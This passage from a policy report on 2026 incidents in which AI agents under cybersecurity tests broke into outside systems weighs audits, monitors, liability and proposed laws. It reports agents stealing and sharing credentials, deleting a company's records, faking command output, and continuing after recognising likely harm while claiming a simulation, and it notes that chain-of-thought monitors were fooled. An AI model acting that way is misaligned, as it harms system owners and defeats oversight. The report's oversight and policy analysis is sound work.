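| Under whose permission? | The prompt, the evaluator's contract, the system owner's consent | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access |
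| On which system? | Network logs from the developer and the victim | Some victims had not noticed the intrusion |
| With what credential? | A log of each credential used and whose it was | Agents passed stolen credentials to one another |
| Who could have stopped it? | Alerts, staff messages, and a list of people able to halt the test | The outside investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to assess its safeguards |

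Identity tokens that name both a user and her agent would help answer the second and fourth questions, but only if someone keeps a record of them.

Developers also need to store logs where agents cannot alter them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages but could not rule it out.

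### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They eventually had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The auditors could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To check whether their collection was complete, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check, but it covers only agents that used the board. An agent that broke into another company without posting there could easily be missing from the collection.

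The transcripts were imperfect evidence. Most were missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset, and none recorded when individual actions happened. At least 96 contained faked command output, and more skilful fakes would have been harder for the investigators to notice.

Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

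The agreed scope limited the investigation more. The investigators answered seven questions, mainly about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. They did not examine the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's own investigation. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did and why, but it contains little about who at OpenAI could have stopped them.

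OpenAI's account only partly fills that gap, and the outside investigators did not check it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the 37-page account leaves out the exact prompt and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face published specific code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI could also redact the outside report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee, but they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Any auditor that needs a company's invitation has the same reason to be lenient in its report.

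### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic could read all the records it had kept, rerun its models and study their internal activity. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents.

The review was fast, but Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment that its first search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, three months before the case Anthropic had thought was its earliest. This brought the total to seven runs.

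The later assessment also corrected the July account, adding that Opus 4.7 had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion could count as damage under the CFAA.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now considers Claude's behaviour misaligned and regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. The new view rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run, with clearer signs that its targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor with only the original transcript could easily have mistaken the simulation excuse for a sincere belief.

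A company that investigates itself also chooses what to publish. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations. Its transcripts could not show everything that happened on the victims' machines, or whether anyone else obtained the stolen credentials.

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Members of Congress want the full findings. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, they told Anthropic that its unwillingness to provide information they requested was "deeply concerning".

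### What outsiders could learn from a public wiki

The researchers who uncovered the DSEwiki episode could investigate without an invitation because the wiki's edit history was public. They could also publish their findings without giving OpenAI a chance to redact them.

Other volunteers built on their data. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. His group has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. This method is more likely to find agents that write like those already known, and could miss a group with different habits. Many of the finds have not been independently confirmed.

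The volunteers could read what the agents posted but generally could not tell who was running them. They had no access to prompts, private reasoning or internal alerts, so they could not tell what the agents' instructions allowed or when OpenAI's staff first noticed. They also could not see agents that read a page without writing on it. The site's owner might find those visits in its access logs, but small sites often delete them after a few weeks.

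### How many transcripts must an auditor read?

Bad runs are rare, so an auditor who reads a random sample will probably miss them. Suppose there are *N* runs, *K* of them bad, and the auditor reads *n* chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six bad ones, which belonged to three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. If the auditor recognises a bad run only half the time, *n*/*N* in the formula becomes *n*/2*N*.

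| Runs read | Finds at least one bad run | Same, if the auditor recognises half | Finds all three incidents, recognising every bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% | Almost never |
| 10,000 | 36% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 73% | 13% |
| 141,006 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

An auditor would therefore have to read about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run. At an hour each, that would take one person about 27 years of full-time work. An hour is optimistic, because Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the known bad runs. Even then, the auditor would usually miss at least one of the three victims.

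An auditor also can't find a run by sampling if it is missing from the collection, as the transcripts behind Anthropic's fourth incident were. The auditor should first check that the list of runs is complete, for example by comparing it with the developer's computing bills and the evaluator's records.

An audit would have to use automated review because there are too many transcripts for people to read. For its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

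Finding the known cases again shows that the search can detect incidents like those four, but not how many unfamiliar incidents it would miss. An outsider could test this better by hiding several kinds of invented bad runs among the real runs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

False alarms are also a problem. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the harmless transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find seven bad runs. Making the reviewer less sensitive would reduce that work but risk missing the real cases.

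Automated reviewers can also repeat the mistakes of the agent they are reviewing. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second copy of the same monitor would probably make the same mistake. Network logs are a useful check because they record a connection to a real company whatever the agent believed. In Anthropic's tests, separate monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught these behaviours.

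### Audits that the law requires or allows

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement.

Annual audits are better at checking whether a company keeps complete logs and follows its procedures than at catching a particular break-in. Two months passed between the first forbidden internet access by OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who came every January would have missed both. An audit that tested the barrier around OpenAI's package service before May might still have prompted the company to rebuild it.

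Auditors also need a standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, warns that people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for predictions about future models, but it matters less for an audit of permissions, since an auditor can check whether a test machine could reach the internet or whether anyone answered an alert.

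The EU's AI Office can investigate but has no duty to audit every year. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

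These powers would let the Office repeat experiments like Anthropic's without depending on the company's goodwill. But a model evaluation doesn't show who ignored an alert in June, so the Office would have to request records of that separately. A developer could also argue that the Act does not cover a research model it never released.

### Who should do it?

Four kinds of auditor could do this work. The last does not yet exist for AI.

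| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid private firm | Set by contract or by an audit law | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Strong on records and network security | Good for the developer; the public may see little |
| Non-profit | By invitation | No fee, but needs the next invitation | Strong on models' behaviour; few staff | Developer can usually redact |
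| Government evaluator | By agreement, or by law in the EU | No need for clients; exposed to politics | Varies between countries | Can protect secrets, but may publish little |
| Accident-investigation board | Could compel evidence | Potentially the strongest | Would have to recruit it | Could publish findings and protect raw logs |

Financial auditing shows the danger of letting a company pay its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting fraud. In response, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

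Some of Anthropic's choices don't fit that standard well. It is working with the consultancy Accenture, which also has a commercial partnership to sell services based on Claude. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose reported buyer, Nvidia, agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic. Both could still do competent work, but readers would have reason to ask whether anyone else had checked it.

METR is in a better position, but its reviews of Anthropic show that what it can examine and publish depends on the terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Since October, Anthropic has given METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access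 to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

The access allowed a fuller investigation, but the resulting report was not fully open. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research and not the intrusions, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on hidden evidence. Unlike with a secret audit, readers therefore know which conclusions require them to trust METR.

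Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, but they can cause incidents themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own account, but someone else should judge whether its precautions were adequate.

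An accident-investigation board would solve more of these problems than the other arrangements. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can require airlines and manufacturers to hand over evidence. People are encouraged to be candid because the board recommends changes but does not punish anyone, and because federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The parties can still use the underlying facts. A similar board for AI could have compared OpenAI's logs with those of Hugging Face and Modal, and asked why the tests resumed on 7 July.

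The board would need staff who understand AI models, many of whom now work for developers or for METR. It would also investigate after the harm had occurred, so it could not replace routine audits. Private firms could carry out those audits if a regulator set the standard and the developer could not dismiss a firm for an unwelcome finding. The Decoder reports a less ambitious proposal from METR. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

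### How an outsider could obtain the logs

A system owner needs only a small part of a developer's records: when the agents connected, which credentials they used, what they copied or changed, and where they sent it. The developer could provide these records without revealing how it trains its models. But an owner without a contract has no general right to them.

The owner should first send a written request that identifies the incident and asks the developer to preserve its records. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for losing electronic records. The letter makes it harder for the developer to claim later that it did not expect a lawsuit.

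If the developer refuses, the owner can sue and demand the logs through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. The owner normally has to state a plausible claim first, which may be difficult without the logs. The developer can ask the court to limit who reads them, but trade secrets rarely justify withholding everything. In the newspapers' copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

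The owner of an affected system who does not know who ran the agents can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to subpoena the cloud company for the operator's identity. DSEwiki's host could have tried this with Microsoft, whose IP addresses appeared in the edit history. English courts can also order a company that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the person responsible.

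The host lives in Austria, but a US federal law lets people involved in a foreign court case ask an American court for evidence held in its district. He would still need a lawyer in each country and a case he was at least seriously preparing to bring, and his loss is only a few weekends of unpaid work. A person whose details appear in the logs has a cheaper option, because the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, though not to the rest of the log. A company such as Hugging Face does not have this right.

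## Which gaps would the proposed laws close?

Lawmakers in Congress and California responded to the summer's intrusions with proposals, and governments and the United Nations put forward their own plans. None of them would close every gap. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, goes furthest because it would make developers liable for what their models do to outsiders and would put government evaluators inside their companies. If it had been in force, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have done little for the volunteer who hosts DSEwiki.

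### The bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of bills on AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that deal directly with the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

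Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cited the intrusions as a reason for it, complaining that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The outline also includes incident reports and civil penalties.

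The Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims would no longer have to prove that someone at the company intended the access or knew about it, which is the hardest part of a claim under the hacking statutes. How much this helps depends on the final wording, especially which losses count and whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution has a defence.

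Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Requiring approval before release would not have affected most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

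The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The stated purpose of the original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, is federal oversight of the development and deployment of advanced AI. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It relies on independent testers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

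Large developers would have had two outside audits a year under the longer draft, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Sixty days passed between the first warning at OpenAI on 8 May and the restart of its tests on 7 July. If an auditor's visits were six months apart and could fall at any time, there would be about a one in three chance of a visit during those 60 days.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would help least with intrusions like these. Its reporting duty would not cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic or Meta intrusions, which all began in tests. Its title also implies a power to shut a model down, but that power would be of little use until somebody noticed the problem, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until the attack was over.

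None of these proposals is law. Targeted News Service reports that the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on 2 December, and that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

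Congress could also pass a law that weakens the present rules. The Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework proposed up to July, but thinks the block on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft could even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

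### OpenAI's request and California's new bill

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

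The request addresses a weakness in SB 53, which lets each developer decide how closely it watches its tests. But OpenAI was already monitoring its agents, and its staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. A monitoring rule would have changed little unless it also specified which alerts must halt a test and who must halt it.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Developers would have to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators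 as independent auditors stationed inside the companies.

Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, notes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would also cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. He traces the bill to recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration, so it is more than a reply to OpenAI. The bill goes well beyond OpenAI's request, because someone outside the company would see what the monitoring found.

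A companion bill, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power that developers use for AI research and require them to devote a minimum share to reducing risk. It might slow the arrival of more capable agents, but it does not address what agents do on other people's computers.

AB 1 has influential backers, including the speaker of the Assembly and Attorney General Bonta, who is suing OpenAI. But up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That analysis ends just before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed the politics. If the legislature passes AB 1 in 2027 as an ordinary statute, it will take effect on 1 January 2028.

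### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's article that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

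The Call is a public promise, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it directly. But in California, a company that made the promise and ignored it could face a claim like Bonta's against OpenAI, which relies partly on OpenAI's assurances about safety. The words "where appropriate" would give the company an easy defence.

On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Secretary-General cannot bind member states, so his call created no new duties. Any resulting treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and ratification can take years. The United States ratified the Convention on Cybercrime in 2006, five years after it opened for signature.

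### The gaps compared

A dash means the texts, sponsors' statements and press accounts cited in this section mention no provision on that point. A bill's final wording may add one.

| Gap | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, revised | AI Kill Switch | OpenAI's request | AB 1 | Paris Call | UN proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No longer needed for a civil claim | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
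| Compensation | Developer liable to third parties | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Testing before release | Government tests, including before internal use | Approval before release | Independent tests, no binding standards | — | Monitoring and security during development | Assessment before internal use | "Where appropriate" | — |
| Notice to affected owners | — | — | — | — | — | — | Shared alerts, with no stated duty to tell owners | — |
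| Permission between organisations | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Audit access | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent testers | Independent testers | — | — | State-assigned evaluators | — | Independent oversight, not yet defined |
| Cross-border enforcement | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | Left to negotiation |

The row on intent is nearly empty because no proposal changes the federal hacking statute. That is probably wise, since without the intent requirement an engineer could go to prison for a badly configured test. The SAFE AI Act would instead make the company financially liable.

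Another plan could close more of the compensation gap. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The EU, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents, including liability for harm during testing.

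The lack of notice to system owners is the easiest gap to close. The proposals follow SB 53 in sending incident reports to governments. One more clause could require a developer whose agents entered an outside system to tell the system's owner, and to include the dates, the credentials the agents used and the data they copied. California could add this clause to AB 1, which already revises the rules on critical safety incidents.

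Permission between organisations is much harder to legislate. The proposals regulate models and the companies that train them, but permission also involves the websites and services that agents visit. The technical standards are still drafts, so a law that required one now might lock in the wrong design. A narrower rule could work sooner, such as a duty to block agents under test from writing to outside sites without the site owner's consent.

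The last row reflects the limits of national law. An American regulator can require OpenAI to open its records in San Francisco, but none of these bills gives an Austrian site owner an easier way to bring a claim there.

### The SAFE AI Act applied to Hugging Face

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so it would have had to become law by early November 2024 to be fully in force by the first warning on 8 May 2026.

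Evaluators would have tested the research model before OpenAI used it internally, but OpenAI could have argued that internal use had not yet begun, because ExploitGym was itself a test. Their tests could also have missed the weak package service, unless the government's standards covered the sandbox as well as the model.

The best opportunity to prevent the attack would have come on 27 June. An evaluator inside OpenAI who saw that day's alert would have had no stake in finishing the run and could have bypassed the on-call staff to escalate it. The Commerce Secretary might not have been able to order a halt then, because agents had taken over only an internal service and the danger may not have looked serious and immediate. But a call from the regulator would probably have delayed the 7 July restart. If OpenAI had then rebuilt the service instead of patching it, the attack would probably not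 have happened.

If the tests had restarted anyway, an emergency order could have ended the attack only after somebody noticed it, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a breach by agents it could not identify. The evaluators could have searched OpenAI's records that day. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so Hugging Face might have learned where the agents came from up to four days earlier.

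If the Act had already been in force, Hugging Face could have sued without proving what anyone at OpenAI intended. It might still have had to argue that the cost of its investigation was a recoverable loss. Passing the Act now would not give it that claim, because American courts presume that a new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly says so.

If Congress passes the Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the evaluators who could advise when to use them would start much later. If the California legislature moves quickly, AB 1 could put state evaluators in the state's laboratories by January 2028.

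### The same Act applied to the wiki

The Act would have changed much less for DSEwiki, because messages on a nearly unused wiki would hardly have justified an emergency order, even at their peak in June.

OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before researchers exposed it on 4 September. An on-site evaluator might also have heard about it and pressed the company to tell the host. But the published descriptions of the Act mention no requirement that would have made OpenAI tell the host.

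The host could perhaps have claimed compensation, if the Act let people outside the United States sue, but a lawyer would have cost more than the claim was worth. Congress could deal with small claims like this by setting a minimum award. American copyright law sets one for registered works, usually at least $750 per work, and the owner does not have to prove any loss.

### Objections

Opponents of new legislation can argue that existing law is enough, since breaking into a computer is already a crime, carelessness can already lead to damages, and California has sued OpenAI without waiting for a new statute. This is a fair argument against requiring approval before release, which the government already comes close to doing in practice. It is much weaker against rules on testing and compensation, because present laws mostly apply after the damage and don't cover an unintended intrusion that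 causes only financial loss. In a September letter to Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Approval rules may also favour large firms, which can afford more staff and withstand delays. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could become a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI made the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it warned Governor Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb the costs. It now says that its own stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

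One reply is to reserve the heavy duties for the largest developers. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act does this. Smaller developers would mainly have to publish a report with each release and report critical incidents within 15 days. But if revenue decides who counts as large, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would avoid the audits even if its models were highly capable. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in AB 1, corresponds more closely to the danger a model poses. Mowshowitz adds that the California bills would put the leading laboratories at a disadvantage, since most of the restrictions would fall on them.

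Slow regulators threaten small firms more than the rules themselves do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier plan for government evaluation with a deadline, after which developers could release a model even if the testers had not finished. A deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also makes the quality of the check depend on the agency's staffing. The institute counts roughly five leading laboratories, few enough for government evaluators to test directly if Congress funds the work.

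Developers facing liability might test less or say less about what went wrong. The SAFE AI Act would address the loss of testing better than liability alone, because government evaluators would test the models whether or not the developer wanted them to. Underreporting is the more serious problem, because even companies required to report incidents could describe them as narrowly as possible. Congress could discourage this by keeping the reports themselves out of lawsuits, as it does for official reports on air crashes.

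Strict rules in one country could also push the work into another. A developer could run its hacking tests from an office abroad, and developers that work only in China would not have to follow an American law. Rules that apply to sales are fairly hard to avoid, because a company that moves its laboratory usually still wants American customers, but they would not cover a research model that is never sold. Congress could close that loophole by applying the duties to any company that sells advanced AI in the United States, wherever it runs its tests.

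Moving researchers and data centres is also difficult and expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in California after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires far less of them than AB 1 would, so their staying does not prove that they would accept the stricter rules. Enforcing the laws against companies that operate entirely abroad would require agreements between governments, and neither of the two countries with the leading developers signed the Paris Call.
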